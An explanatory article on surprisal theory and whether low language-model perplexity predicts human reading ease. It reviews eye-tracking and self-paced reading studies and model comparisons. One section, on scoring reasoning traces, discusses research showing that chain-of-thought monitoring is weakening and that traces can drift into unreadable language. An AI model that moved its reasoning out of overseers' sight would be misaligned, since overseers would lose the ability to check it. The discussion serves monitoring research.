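# Surprisal theory and whether low language-model perplexity predicts human reading ease

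## Surprisal, perplexity and how reading effort is measured

Surprisal theory is a psycholinguistic account of why some words take longer to read than others. It holds that the effort of reading a word is proportional to how unexpected the word is in its context. After "The children went outside to", most people pass quickly over "play" and slow down at "vote". *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (Hao, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2020) cites eye-movement studies from the early 1980s that found this pattern. Readers skipped predictable words or glanced at them briefly, and looked longer at words that did not fit.

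To test the theory, researchers need a probability for every word in a text, which they get from language models. AI developers combine these probabilities over a whole text to get perplexity, their standard score for how well a model predicts. Because perplexity uses the same probabilities as tests of the theory, people may assume that a text with low perplexity is easy to read.

### Language models, tokens and surprisal

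A language model assigns a probability to every possible string of words. In practice, it does this one word at a time, giving the probability of each possible next word based on the words so far. The simplest kind, an n-gram model, uses only the last n − 1 words and counts how often each word followed them in a body of text. Modern models are neural networks that use much more context.

Most modern models predict tokens instead of words. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list. GPT-2, a widely used model from 2019, has 50,257 of them. Grammar has little influence on where the text is split. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "don't", which GPT-2 splits into "don" and "'t", while the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed text, splits it into "do" and "n't".

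The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A word that had to come next carries zero bits. As the probability approaches zero, surprisal grows without limit. (Some papers use natural logarithms and report nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

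When a model splits a word into several tokens, researchers add up the tokens' surprisals. This works because the probability of a two-token word is the probability of its first token times the probability of the second given the first, and logarithms turn products into sums. If a model gives "don" a probability of 1/8 and then "'t" a probability of 1/2, the word has a probability of 1/16, and its surprisal is 3 + 1 = 4 bits. Deciding where a word begins and ends is harder. A comma is inside "1,000" but marks a clause boundary after "end", and many tokenizers attach the space between two words to the second one. Kiegeland and colleagues complain that studies patch such cases differently, so two papers reporting "word surprisal" may not have computed quite the same thing.

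### Perplexity, and what the average leaves out

Perplexity is two to the power of the average surprisal in bits:

perplexity = 2^( (1/N) × Σ surprisal(wᵢ) )

Here N is the number of words, or of tokens if the calculation runs over tokens. Take a text of four words:

| Word | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 2nd | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 3rd | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| 4th | 1/64 | 6 bits |

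The total is 12 bits and the average is 3 bits per word, so the perplexity is 2³ = 8. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words. Perplexity doesn't show how surprisal is distributed across the words. The last word accounts for half of the 12 bits here, but a text of four words at 3 bits each would have the same perplexity.

Dividing by N removes the effect of text length. That is sensible for comparing models, but a reader has to get through every word. If each word takes a basic time *a* plus a further time *b* for each bit of surprisal, as surprisal theory holds, the whole text takes *a* × N + *b* × (total bits), and both terms grow with length. Adding four highly predictable words of 1 bit each to the four-word text raises the total from 12 bits to 16 but lowers the average from 3 bits per word to 2. The perplexity score therefore improves,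 halving from 8 to 4, even though the theory predicts that the longer text takes more time to read.

Perplexity also depends on the unit used for averaging. If a tokenizer had split one of the original four words in two and the total were still 12 bits, the average would be 2.4 bits per token and the perplexity about 5.3. Hao and colleagues therefore treat perplexities as comparable only between models that share a vocabulary. Their results show that other comparisons can mislead. On the same newspaper text, the neural model XLNet had a perplexity of 489 and a simple five-word n-gram model had a perplexity of 169, yet XLNet's surprisals predicted reading times better.

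### Surprisal theory in Hale and Levy

Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed surprisal as a measure of the effort of reading a word. The model uses a grammar in which each rule (for instance, that a noun phrase can consist of a determiner and a noun) has a probability, which Hale estimated from a sample of parsed text. A parser goes through the sentence word by word and keeps every analysis that fits the words so far. The total probability of those analyses is the prefix probability. It stays the same or falls with each new word as analyses are ruled out, and in Hale's view ruling them out is the reader's work. A word's surprisal is the logarithm of the ratio of the prefix probability before the word to the prefix probability after it.

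Hale's first example is "The horse raced past the barn fell", a garden-path sentence, meaning one whose opening invites a wrong analysis. Readers take "raced" as the main verb until "fell" forces them to understand a horse that somebody raced past the barn. With a toy grammar of about a dozen rules, no word before "fell" has a surprisal above 1 bit. The surprisal of "fell" is 5.9 bits because the prefix probability drops about sixtyfold there. In a second example, adding words that block the wrong analysis early lowers the surprisal of the final verb, as expected. "Resigned" has a surprisal of 6.7 bits in "the banker told about the buy-back resigned", but 5.9 when the sentence begins "the banker who was told". Hale's parser holds all the analyses at once and never goes back to repair a mistake, and the predicted slowdown comes entirely from the probability lost.

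Why should effort follow the logarithm of probability, and not probability itself? Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, a manuscript that later papers cite by its publication date of 2008, offered a reason. Levy describes a reader partway through a sentence as holding a probability distribution over all the complete structures the sentence might turn out to have. A new word changes that distribution. Levy's one stipulation is that difficulty equals the size of the change, which he measures by relative entropy (also called Kullback–Leibler divergence):

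D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(T) × log [ new(T) / old(T) ]

The sum is over the structures T that remain possible after the new word. Levy then proves that this quantity equals the word's surprisal, whatever form the structures take.

To see why, suppose a reader is considering four structures with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the next word fits only the last two. The word's probability is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so its surprisal is 2 bits. The reader drops the first two structures and rescales the other two to sum to one, which raises each from 1/8 to 1/2. Both grow by a factor of 4, which is one over the word's probability. Since the ratio inside the logarithm is the same for both remaining structures, the relative entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The general proof follows the same steps, since the probabilities of the remaining structures always grow by one over the word's probability.

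Levy notes that the equality can fail if the context outside the sentence changes while the reader is taking in the word, because the common factor may then no longer be common. The equality also depends on how structures are defined. Each structure contains the complete string of words, so "she sat on the sofa" and "she sat on the couch" count as different structures even if a reader draws no distinction between them. Surprisal therefore includes the effort of finding out which wording the writer chose. Someone who thinks that effort goes only into updating the meaning has a reason to reject the equation.

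In Levy's theory, grammar and meaning affect reading difficulty only through the word probabilities they produce, which he calls a causal bottleneck. Two models that assign the same probabilities therefore make the same predictions about reading, however different they are inside, so a neural network can be useful without resembling a human parser. For the same reason, accurate predictions are limited evidence about how readers form their expectations. An earlier study of British newspaper reading found that a word's probability given only the previous word predicted eye movements, and the study came close to concluding that readers track word pairs. Levy replied that pair probabilities might correlate with the richer expectations readers have. He could point to later work in which the word-pair effect disappeared when experimenters tightly controlled how predictable people found the words.

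Strictly speaking, the probabilities in surprisal theory are the reader's, and Kiegeland and colleagues describe language models as approximations to a human distribution that nobody can observe. Researchers can estimate it more directly with a cloze task, in which people see the start of a sentence and guess the next word, but these estimates are imprecise. The cloze data that Hao and colleagues used came from 272 people, with about 25 guesses per word, so even a word guessed only once gets a probability of about 1/25, or a surprisal of 4.6 bits, and words that nobody guessed get a probability of zero. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, estimate that matching a language model's precision would take millions of guesses per context. They used models for most of their work and found that reading time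 rose roughly linearly with surprisal.

### Measuring reading effort

In self-paced reading, dashes or blanks hide the text on a screen. Each key press uncovers the next word and usually covers the previous one, and the computer records the time between presses. The method is cheap, but participants cannot skip a word or look back at one. They also tend to press the key before they have finished processing a difficult word, so part of the delay often appears on the next word.

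In eye-tracking studies, readers see the full text while a camera records their eye movements. The eyes move in jumps and rest on one spot for a fraction of a second at a time; each rest is called a fixation. Researchers derive several measures from the recording. Suppose a reader looks at a word for 220 milliseconds, shifts to another point in the same word for 180, jumps back to an earlier word for 250, returns to the original word for 150 and then reads on.

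| Measure | What it counts | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | The first fixation on the word | 220 ms |
| Gaze duration | All fixations from first landing on the word until the eyes first leave it | 400 ms |
| Go-past duration | All fixations from first landing on the word until the eyes move beyond it, including those on earlier words | 800 ms |
| Total fixation duration | All fixations on the word itself, whenever they happen | 550 ms |

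The jump back is called a regression, which is unrelated to the statistical method. A skip is a word that the eyes pass over without landing on, and readers often skip short and predictable words. The measures can disagree because gaze duration leaves out any difficulty that the reader resolves by going back, while go-past duration counts all of that rereading toward the word that prompted it. A text could well produce short gaze durations and still make readers go back often, so no single measure fully captures reading ease.

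Reading times also depend on factors other than surprisal. Long words and rare words take longer to read, and rare words tend to be both long and hard to predict. Researchers therefore test what surprisal adds to a regression that already includes these other factors. Hao and colleagues used the Dundee Corpus, a record of ten people reading about 56,000 words of editorials from *The Independent*. Their baseline regression predicted the time on each word from its length and frequency, the length and frequency of the previous word, the position in the text, and whether the reader had fixated the previous word. They then added the surprisal of the current word and, to capture delayed effects, that of the previous word, and refitted the regression.

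The score is the gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal to a regression. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density that the regression assigns to the observed reading times. For gaze duration, the gain was 333 with surprisals from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 149 with those from a two-word n-gram model, so GPT-2's surprisals were more informative about where these ten readers slowed down.

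Such gains can look large even when the effects are small. In an ordinary regression with normally distributed errors, the gain equals half the number of observations times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old squared error to the new. With 100,000 observations, cutting the squared error by 0.5% yields a gain of about 250. Because the gain depends on the number of observations, it is much better suited to comparing scoring models on the same reading data than to comparing results across datasets. Adding a variable can also improve the fit by chance, so Shain and colleagues ran their comparisons on portions of the data that they had not used to fit their regressions.

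How well surprisal fits reading times doesn't depend on its overall level. If every surprisal in a text were half as large, the regression slope would double and the fit would stay the same, but perplexity in the four-word example would fall from 8 to about 2.8. The fit depends on which words get more surprisal than others. A model can therefore get better at predicting text without getting better at predicting reading times, and the largest models do fit reading times worse than some smaller ones.

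### Two senses of "low perplexity"

Perplexity always describes a text and a scoring model together, so it can fall for two quite different reasons.

Perplexity can fall because the model improved while the text stayed the same. This is usually what AI developers mean when they report a fall. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using perplexity to compare models from different companies, and published OpenAI's own measurements as a start. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed those figures, which cover 13 models scored on one fixed set of material from OpenAI's codebase. The logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with the equivalent curve for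 Anthropic, under the name "pretraining loss". These improvements in the models did not make OpenAI's code any easier for programmers to read. Similarly, the Dundee editorials had a perplexity of 291 under a two-word n-gram model and 88 under GPT-2, although the record of how the ten participants read them was the same in both cases.

Perplexity can also fall because the text is more predictable while the model stays the same. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, compared texts this way, using a small model to score a large collection and decide which parts to keep for training a bigger one. Only this kind of comparison could show which of two texts is easier to read, but the scores also depend on the scoring model's training data. One of the five-word n-gram models that Hao and colleagues trained on the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 141 on held-out text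 from the same collection and 206 on the Dundee editorials. Much of that gap presumably reflects how closely each text resembled the training data, so it would be rash to infer that the British editorials are correspondingly harder to read.

The two senses can even conflict. Researchers at OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity (the first sense) are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) counts this among the signs that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

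### Why score reasoning traces this way

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. People who oversee AI systems want to read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that overseers have a chance to spot an intention to misbehave when systems think in human language, but that this chance may be fragile. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a typical arrangement in which one AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

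Reasoning traces may become completely unreadable. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, and that reward doesn't depend on how the trace is worded. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved that this kind of training sets no upper limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas training a model to imitate written examples does. They define drift as the relative entropy between the distribution of human language and the model's own. The distribution of human language can't be computed, so in their experiments they had other language models read part of a trace and guess the answer it was leading to. Traces can also be graded against a rubric. The one in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) runs from 0, for gibberish or a trace in the wrong language, to 4,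 for reasoning that the user can follow easily.

Perplexity would be much easier to measure, because a small model can score a trace in a single pass, without human readers, a rubric or an answer key. The surprisal of each token also shows where the text becomes strange. There is a reasonable argument that a trace full of improbable words should be hard to read. According to surprisal theory, improbable words take more effort to read, and a model trained mostly on human writing roughly approximates the human distribution that Sullivan and Koller could not compute.

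The argument depends on three assumptions that surprisal theory does not supply. The first is that the scoring model's predictions resemble the expectations of the person reading the trace, who may be a specialist used to wording to which a general model assigns low probability. The second is that a relation researchers established between words within ordinary prose also holds between whole texts of a very unusual kind. The third is that people who read a trace quickly also tend to be able to follow its reasoning, which an overseer needs to do.

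Perplexity does not account for length, which is a problem because reasoning traces can be very long. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) penalizes length, repeated steps and backtracking, partly on the grounds that wordiness adds to the load on human readers. Repeated steps can also lower perplexity, because the scoring model assigns high probability to a step restated in nearly the same words. Average surprisal then falls even though the reader has more to read.

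## Six reading datasets: reading time rises with surprisal

Surprisal theory predicts that each extra bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, were the first to test the shape of this relation over a wide range of probabilities, and they found that it was linear. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, give its slope as 3.75 milliseconds per bit. At that rate, a word with a one-in-a-million chance of coming next (about 20 bits) takes about 75 milliseconds longer to read than a word that was certain to come next.

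Smith and Levy used gaze durations from the ten Dundee readers, and self-paced reading times from students who read short passages of American English. They estimated word probabilities with a three-word n-gram model, adjusted to give higher probabilities to words that had already appeared in the text. Their regression did not assume a straight line, but the curve relating reading time to surprisal stayed close to straight over six orders of magnitude of probability. A drop in probability from 1/100,000 to 1/1,000,000 slowed readers as much as a drop from 1/10 to 1/100. Nine of the ten Dundee readers showed the effect individually. In the eye-tracking data, the delay occurred on the improbable word and the one after it, while in self-paced reading it began on the next word and lasted for three words. The total delay was nearly the same with both methods.

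Smith and Levy's results imply that the reading time for a word with a probability of 1/100 is closer to that for a fully predictable word than to that for a one-in-a-million word. Psychologists had commonly assumed that differences in probability among very unlikely words don't affect readers.

Smith and Levy also offered an explanation that doesn't depend on Levy's argument about updating sentence structures. They assumed that people process a word in small fragments, and that the time for each fragment depends on its probability. The fragments' probabilities multiply to give the word's probability, but their processing times add up. They proved that, as the number of fragments grows, the total time approaches a multiple of the word's surprisal for almost any rule relating a fragment's probability to its processing time.

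For example, suppose the effort of processing a fragment is one minus its probability. If readers processed words whole, words with probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000 would both take almost exactly 1 unit of effort. If each word consists of 100 equally probable fragments, the words take about 6.7 and 12.9 units. The less probable word now takes nearly twice the effort, and its surprisal is exactly twice as high.

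### Three predictions about improbable words

Researchers have proposed three shapes for the relation, each with a different account of what readers do.

If readers process words in advance in proportion to how probable they are, reading time should fall linearly as probability rises. Readers would do almost no advance work on a word with a probability of 1/1,000, so making it ten times less likely should barely change its reading time.

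If readers spend their time revising a probability distribution over interpretations, as Levy proposed, reading time should rise in a straight line with surprisal.

A steeper curve would fit a tendency linguists call uniform information density. Speakers seem to lengthen or shorten parts of what they say so that information arrives at a fairly even rate. They would have good reason to do so if highly surprising words were disproportionately hard to process.

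The table shows how much longer each account predicts a word will take to read than a word that was certain to come next. For illustration, every curve is set to 60 milliseconds at 16 bits of surprisal. The steepest curve uses the square of surprisal.

| Probability | Surprisal | Linear in probability | Linear in surprisal | Surprisal squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 30 ms | 4 ms | 0.2 ms |
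| 1/16 | 4 bits | 56 ms | 15 ms | 4 ms |
| 1/256 | 8 bits | 60 ms | 30 ms | 15 ms |
| 1/65,536 | 16 bits | 60 ms | 60 ms | 60 ms |

As surprisal rises from 8 to 16 bits, the first account predicts almost no change in reading time, the straight line predicts an increase of 30 milliseconds, and the steepest curve predicts an increase of 45. A good test therefore needs many improbable words and a way to distinguish their probabilities.

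### The test on 2.2 million data points

Shain and colleagues ran this test on six public collections of English reading data.

| Dataset | Method | Readers | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Self-paced reading of short passages | 35 | 136,907 |
| Dundee | Eye tracking, newspaper articles | 10 | 408,439 |
| GECO | Eye tracking, an Agatha Christie novel | 14 | 374,179 |
| Natural Stories | Self-paced reading of ten stories and nonfiction pieces | 178 | 1,013,377 |
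| Natural Stories Maze | Choosing the true next word from a pair | 95 | 97,527 |
| Provo | Eye tracking, 55 short passages from online sources | 84 | 213,224 |

Nearly half the data points come from Natural Stories, a self-paced reading dataset whose creators edited the texts to include more rare words and constructions than usual. The analysis excluded its readers who answered fewer than five of eight comprehension questions correctly. The remaining reading times therefore come mostly from people who followed the text, and provide little evidence about what happens when readers don't.

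The surprisals came from five language models. Two were relatively simple: a five-word n-gram model and a parser that predicts words from possible sentence structures. The other three were the neural networks GPT-2 Small, GPT-J and GPT-3.

Shain and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate how a word affects reading at any later moment, such as half a second after the reader reaches it. Ordinary regressions, by contrast, assume that a word's effect spills over by a fixed number of words and stays the same throughout the experiment. The networks could learn a relation of any shape between surprisal and reading time. The researchers also trained restricted versions, in which the effect had to be linear in probability or in surprisal raised to the power 1/2, 3/4, 1, 4/3 or 2. A power of 1 gives the linear relation that surprisal theory predicts. They trained each version on about half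 of the data, tuned it on a quarter, and compared the versions on the remaining quarter.

Across all datasets and language models, the straight line predicted the unseen reading times significantly better than any other restricted version, and the version linear in probability did worst. Allowing the curve to take any shape did not significantly improve on the straight line. If effort were linear in probability, the curve should have been almost flat beyond about 6 bits, where probability falls below 2%, but reading times kept rising.

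The evidence against a steeper curve is weaker. Shain and colleagues found that raising surprisal to slightly different powers often worked almost equally well, so they could not rule out a slight upward bend, although they consider squared surprisal too steep. On the Natural Stories self-paced reading data, a power of 4/3 fit better than a straight line. With surprisals from GPT-J, the best-fitting power was 4/3, and with those from GPT-3 it was 2.

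Shain and colleagues give little weight to the results for the two larger models, because GPT-2 Small predicted reading times better overall and showed no such bend. They also suspect that GPT-3 had seen some of the texts in training, since all of them are online. Memorization would lower surprisal most for the most unexpected words, so long delays would correspond to a smaller range of surprisal and a straight line would appear to curve upwards. Memorization would also lower a text's perplexity without making the text easier for a person who had never read it.

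### GPT-2 against GPT-3 and against human guesses

GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-3 has 175 billion, more than 1,000 times as many. It was also trained on much more text and has lower perplexity. But Shain and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's surprisals predicted reading times substantially better than GPT-3's. They also predicted reading times better than surprisals from the n-gram model and the parser. GPT-2 Small's advantage over GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, was not significant when the curve relating surprisal to reading time could take any shape.

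A model that predicts text better can thus predict reading times less accurately, a pattern that other researchers have since found across many model sizes. Someone choosing a model to estimate reading effort therefore has no reason to assume that the newest and largest one will give the best estimate.

The Provo dataset includes human guesses for every word, so surprisals based on those guesses can be compared with a language model's. GPT-2 Small's surprisals predicted reading times better in every comparison, and the difference was significant for gaze duration and go-past duration. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) also reports that language models generally predict reading times better than human guesses do.

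A language model can capture readers' expectations better than their own guesses do, probably in part because a few dozen guesses cannot separate improbable words from very improbable ones. A guessing task also gives people time to think, so they may settle on different words from the ones they half expect while reading. For short English passages like those in Provo, at least, a small language model seems to be a reasonable substitute for the reader's own expectations.

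### An experiment that favoured raw probability

*Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic* (Brothers and Kuperberg, 2021) challenged Smith and Levy's result. In natural texts, predictable words also tend to be common words, and three-word probabilities correlate at about 0.8 with word frequency. The effect of frequency on reading time is logarithmic. Smith and Levy had controlled for frequency, but imperfect measurements could have caused some of its effect to be attributed to predictability.

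Brothers and Kuperberg therefore ran a controlled experiment. They wrote three sentences for each of 216 words, making the word highly predictable, moderately predictable or almost unpredictable. For example, people expect "glasses" if a woman with terrible vision has to wear something, but not if they know only that her mother insists she wear something. In a cloze task with about 90 guesses per sentence, people guessed the word 91%, 20% and 1% of the time on average. The words just before and after the critical word were the same in all three versions.

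In self-paced reading, 216 participants spent an average of 933 milliseconds reading the critical word and the next two words when the critical word was highly predictable. They spent 953 milliseconds when it was moderately predictable and 957 when it was almost unpredictable. The table compares these differences with those each account would predict for the same total slowdown of 24 milliseconds.

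| Drop in probability | Observed | Linear in probability | Linear in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% to 20% | 20 ms | 19 ms | 8 ms |
| 20% to 1% | 4 ms | 5 ms | 16 ms |

A second experiment gave the same pattern with a much larger effect. Thirty-six students heard the start of a sentence and then named a picture of the missing word. Their average naming times were 424, 597 and 644 milliseconds. A curve linear in probability fitted the data better than a logarithmic one for all 36 participants. Brothers and Kuperberg also pooled eight earlier eye-tracking experiments, with 218 readers in total, and again found a linear relation with probability.

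They considered the objection that human guesses are too coarse to distinguish between improbable words. To check, they added probabilities from an n-gram model and a neural network to their analysis. Neither explained any further variation in reading times, and the effect of the human guesses remained strong.

In *Are word predictability effects really linear?*, Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) reanalysed both experiments with probabilities from GPT-2 Small. With human guesses, they found the same shape as Brothers and Kuperberg. With GPT-2, reading times rose in a straight line with surprisal over more than 11 bits. In both experiments, adding GPT-2's surprisal to its raw probability improved the predictions, but adding raw probability to surprisal did not. In the reading experiment, GPT-2's probabilities fitted the times about as well as the human guesses did.

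The human guesses and GPT-2 often ranked the sentences differently. After "The web had been spun by the", most people guess "spider". GPT-2 also assigns some probability to "large", which could continue as "large spider" or, if the web is a metaphor, "large multinational". Shain and colleagues suggest that guessing tasks draw out stereotyped answers and underestimate alternatives like "large". They could not reanalyse the eight eye-tracking experiments because the data for individual sentences were not public.

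Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic*, then used Brothers and Kuperberg's sentences in a new eye-tracking experiment. They found a logarithmic relation between probability and both first fixation duration and gaze duration, which was clearest with GPT-2's probabilities. Word skipping appeared to follow the same pattern. Because the original experiment measured key presses, the new one doesn't show what an exact repeat would find. Shain also co-authored the replication, so it is less independent of the earlier work than it might seem.

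The remaining disagreement matters less for perplexity than for theories of reading, because perplexity is calculated from a language model's surprisals. Reading time rises almost linearly with GPT-2's surprisals, even in Brothers and Kuperberg's data.

### Eleven languages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English. To test other languages, Wilcox and colleagues used eye-tracking records of people reading 12 short encyclopedia-style articles in their native language. Translators had matched the content across languages, and each language had 29 to 54 readers. The sample included seven Indo-European languages and Finnish, Hebrew, Korean and Turkish, which belong to four other families.

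Adding surprisal from mGPT, a multilingual neural model, to word length and frequency improved predictions of gaze duration in all eleven languages. Each bit of surprisal added between 2 and 4 milliseconds on the word itself and up to 2 more on the next word, a strikingly narrow range given how much these languages differ in word order and grammar. Curves relating surprisal to reading time did not predict reading times significantly better than straight lines in any language.

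Wilcox and colleagues also tested whether readers respond to uncertainty before they know the next word. They measured uncertainty as the average surprisal of the possible next words, weighted by the probability a model gives each one. When they combined the languages, adding this measure predicted reading times slightly better than surprisal alone. Readers may therefore take extra time where many continuations are possible, even if the next word turns out to be easy.

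### What a straight line means for perplexity

In surprisal theory, as *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) also formulates it, the time on a word is a constant *a* plus a slope *b* times the word's surprisal. For a text of N words, that gives

reading time = N × (*a* + *b* × average surprisal) = N × (*a* + *b* × log₂ perplexity)

If reading time rises linearly with surprisal, a text's length and average surprisal are enough to predict its total reading time, whether the surprisal is spread evenly or concentrated in a few words.

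With any other shape, the predicted reading effort also depends on how surprisal is distributed across the words. The earlier four-word text, with surprisals of 1, 2, 3 and 6 bits, has the same perplexity as a four-word text with 3 bits on every word. The table shows the total predicted effort for each text under four different curves. The units differ from row to row, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

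| Cost of a word | Uneven text | Even text |
|---|---|---|
| One minus its probability | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Its surprisal | 12 | 12 |
| Its surprisal to the power 4/3 | 18.7 | 17.3 |
| Its surprisal squared | 50 | 36 |

If reading time depended on raw probability, the even text would take longer to read. If reading time rose faster than linearly with surprisal, the uneven text would take longer. Its surprisal-related reading time would be 8% longer if that time rose with surprisal to the power of 4/3, and 39% longer if it rose with the square. Since Shain and colleagues could not exclude a slight upward curve, average surprisal may somewhat underestimate the effort of reading a mostly predictable text with a few very strange words.

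Smith and Levy point out that how unevenly surprisal is spread across a text or speech could matter even if reading time rises linearly with surprisal. Listeners cannot slow a speaker down, so a run of improbable words may arrive faster than they can process it and overload their working memory. Readers set their own pace, so they are less exposed to this problem.

Halving a text's perplexity lowers its average surprisal by 1 bit per word, which saves about 4 milliseconds per word at Smith and Levy's slope. Participants in Brothers and Kuperberg's reading experiment spent roughly 300 milliseconds on each word, so the saving is a little over 1%, or about 4 seconds in the 5 minutes it would take to read 1,000 words. Real texts may differ by more, because the slope holds word length and frequency constant, and low-perplexity texts often have shorter and more common words. Even so, cutting a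 text's length by a tenth would save far more time than halving its perplexity.

The equation extends a result about single words to whole texts and assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same from one text to another. They may not, because other things also affect reading effort. Shain and colleagues explicitly do not commit to Levy's causal bottleneck. They describe surprisal as an important cause of difficulty but not the only one, and list other influences that experiments have identified, including word frequency, repetition, the distance between grammatically related words, and garden-path sentences, where readers slow down more than surprisal predicts.

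Surprisal also underpredicts how much ungrammatical sentences slow readers. One example in Wilcox's seminar slides, *Going Beyond "Humanlike"*, is a sentence about "the authors" that uses "is" where the grammar requires "are". A regression using surprisal, word length and frequency predicted that the error would slow readers by 12 milliseconds, about a tenth of the delay that Wilcox measured.

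## Seventeen language models: the larger ones predict reading times worse

GPT-2 Small predicted reading times better than the far larger GPT-3, which contradicted what researchers had believed a few years earlier. If readers slow down at words they find unpredictable, a model that predicts text more accurately should better estimate where they slow down. The first systematic comparisons of models supported this.

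### Small models: lower perplexity, better fit

In *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function*, Goodkind and Bicknell (2018) compared how well seven models predicted the gaze durations of the ten Dundee readers. Four were n-gram models, and the fifth was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. The other two blended the LSTM's probabilities with those of the five-word n-gram model. All seven were trained on the same 800 million words of news.

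| Model | Perplexity on Dundee | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word n-gram | 291 | 151 |
| Three-word n-gram | 191 | 218 |
| Four-word n-gram | 172 | 224 |
| Five-word n-gram | 169 | 228 |
| LSTM | 113 | 231 |
| Blend, equal weights | 76 | 280 |
| Blend, weights chosen for lowest perplexity | 73 | 284 |

A linear fit on perplexity explained 94% of the variation in gain between models. The LSTM was the clearest exception, since its perplexity was a third lower than the five-word n-gram model's but its gain was only 3 points higher. The estimated effect of surprisal hardly depended on the model. With surprisals from either the best or the worst model, a tenfold drop in a word's probability added about 3 milliseconds to its gaze duration.

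Goodkind and Bicknell assumed that people still predicted the next word much better than any model did, so every drop in perplexity would bring a model closer to human readers.

*On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to more than two dozen models, trained on up to 42 million tokens, and to three sets of reading data: Dundee, Brown and Natural Stories. The models included Transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and most later language models. Models with lower perplexity again generally fitted reading times better, but the type of model also mattered. On Dundee, n-gram models trained on the two smallest collections had about twice the perplexity of the neural models and still fitted better on average. Among models with similar perplexity, those that scored higher on 34 tests of grammar did not fit reading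 times significantly better.

Hao and colleagues soon found that the straight-line relation did not always hold for neural models, and a clearer exception came from Japanese. In *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021) trained 111 models on English and 111 on Japanese, varying the type of model, the amount of text and the length of training. In English, models with lower perplexity generally fit reading times better (a rank correlation of −0.87, where −1 would mean that lower perplexity always went with a better fit). Japanese models with a perplexity above 400 showed a weaker version of this pattern (−0.68). Below 400 the relation changed direction (+0.53), so models that predicted Japanese text better tended to predict reading times worse. The best fit came from an LSTM trained on a tenth of the available text for only 1,000 updates, while others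 were trained for 100,000.

There was much less Japanese data, about 6,000 reading times against 215,000 in English, and each Japanese reading time covered a whole phrase instead of a single word. Wilcox, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages*, later trained 104 small Transformers on 13 languages, not including Japanese. Lower perplexity went with a better fit to reading times in every language except German and Finnish.

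### Seventeen models in three families

Most of the models in these studies were fairly small and trained by the researchers themselves. In a side analysis published in 2022, Oh, Schuler and a colleague noticed the opposite pattern across the four sizes of GPT-2, with larger models predicting reading times worse, but they did not test it for statistical significance. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, then ran a full test on 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families. GPT-Neo, from the research group EleutherAI, and OPT, from Meta, are openly available.

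| Family | Models | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 124 million to 1.6 billion | about 15 billion tokens |
| GPT-Neo | 5 | 125 million to 20 billion | about 247 billion tokens |
| OPT | 8 | 125 million to 66 billion | about 180 billion tokens |

Models within a family share their training data and most of their design, and differ mainly in size. Comparing them therefore shows the effect of size much more clearly than comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 does.

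Oh and Schuler used the self-paced reading times of 181 people on the ten Natural Stories texts and the go-past durations of the ten Dundee readers. They dropped Natural Stories readers who answered three or fewer comprehension questions correctly, and set aside about half of each dataset for significance tests. The remaining data contained 384,905 reading times from Natural Stories and 98,115 from Dundee.

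Oh and Schuler's baseline regression included word length, the word's position in the sentence and, for eye tracking, whether the reader had fixated the previous word and how far the eyes had just jumped. They then added surprisals from one model at a time and recorded how much the fit improved. The baseline allowed each word its own average reading time, but its omission of word frequency is a weakness. In the 2022 analysis of GPT-2, the larger models still fitted worse after the researchers added frequency.

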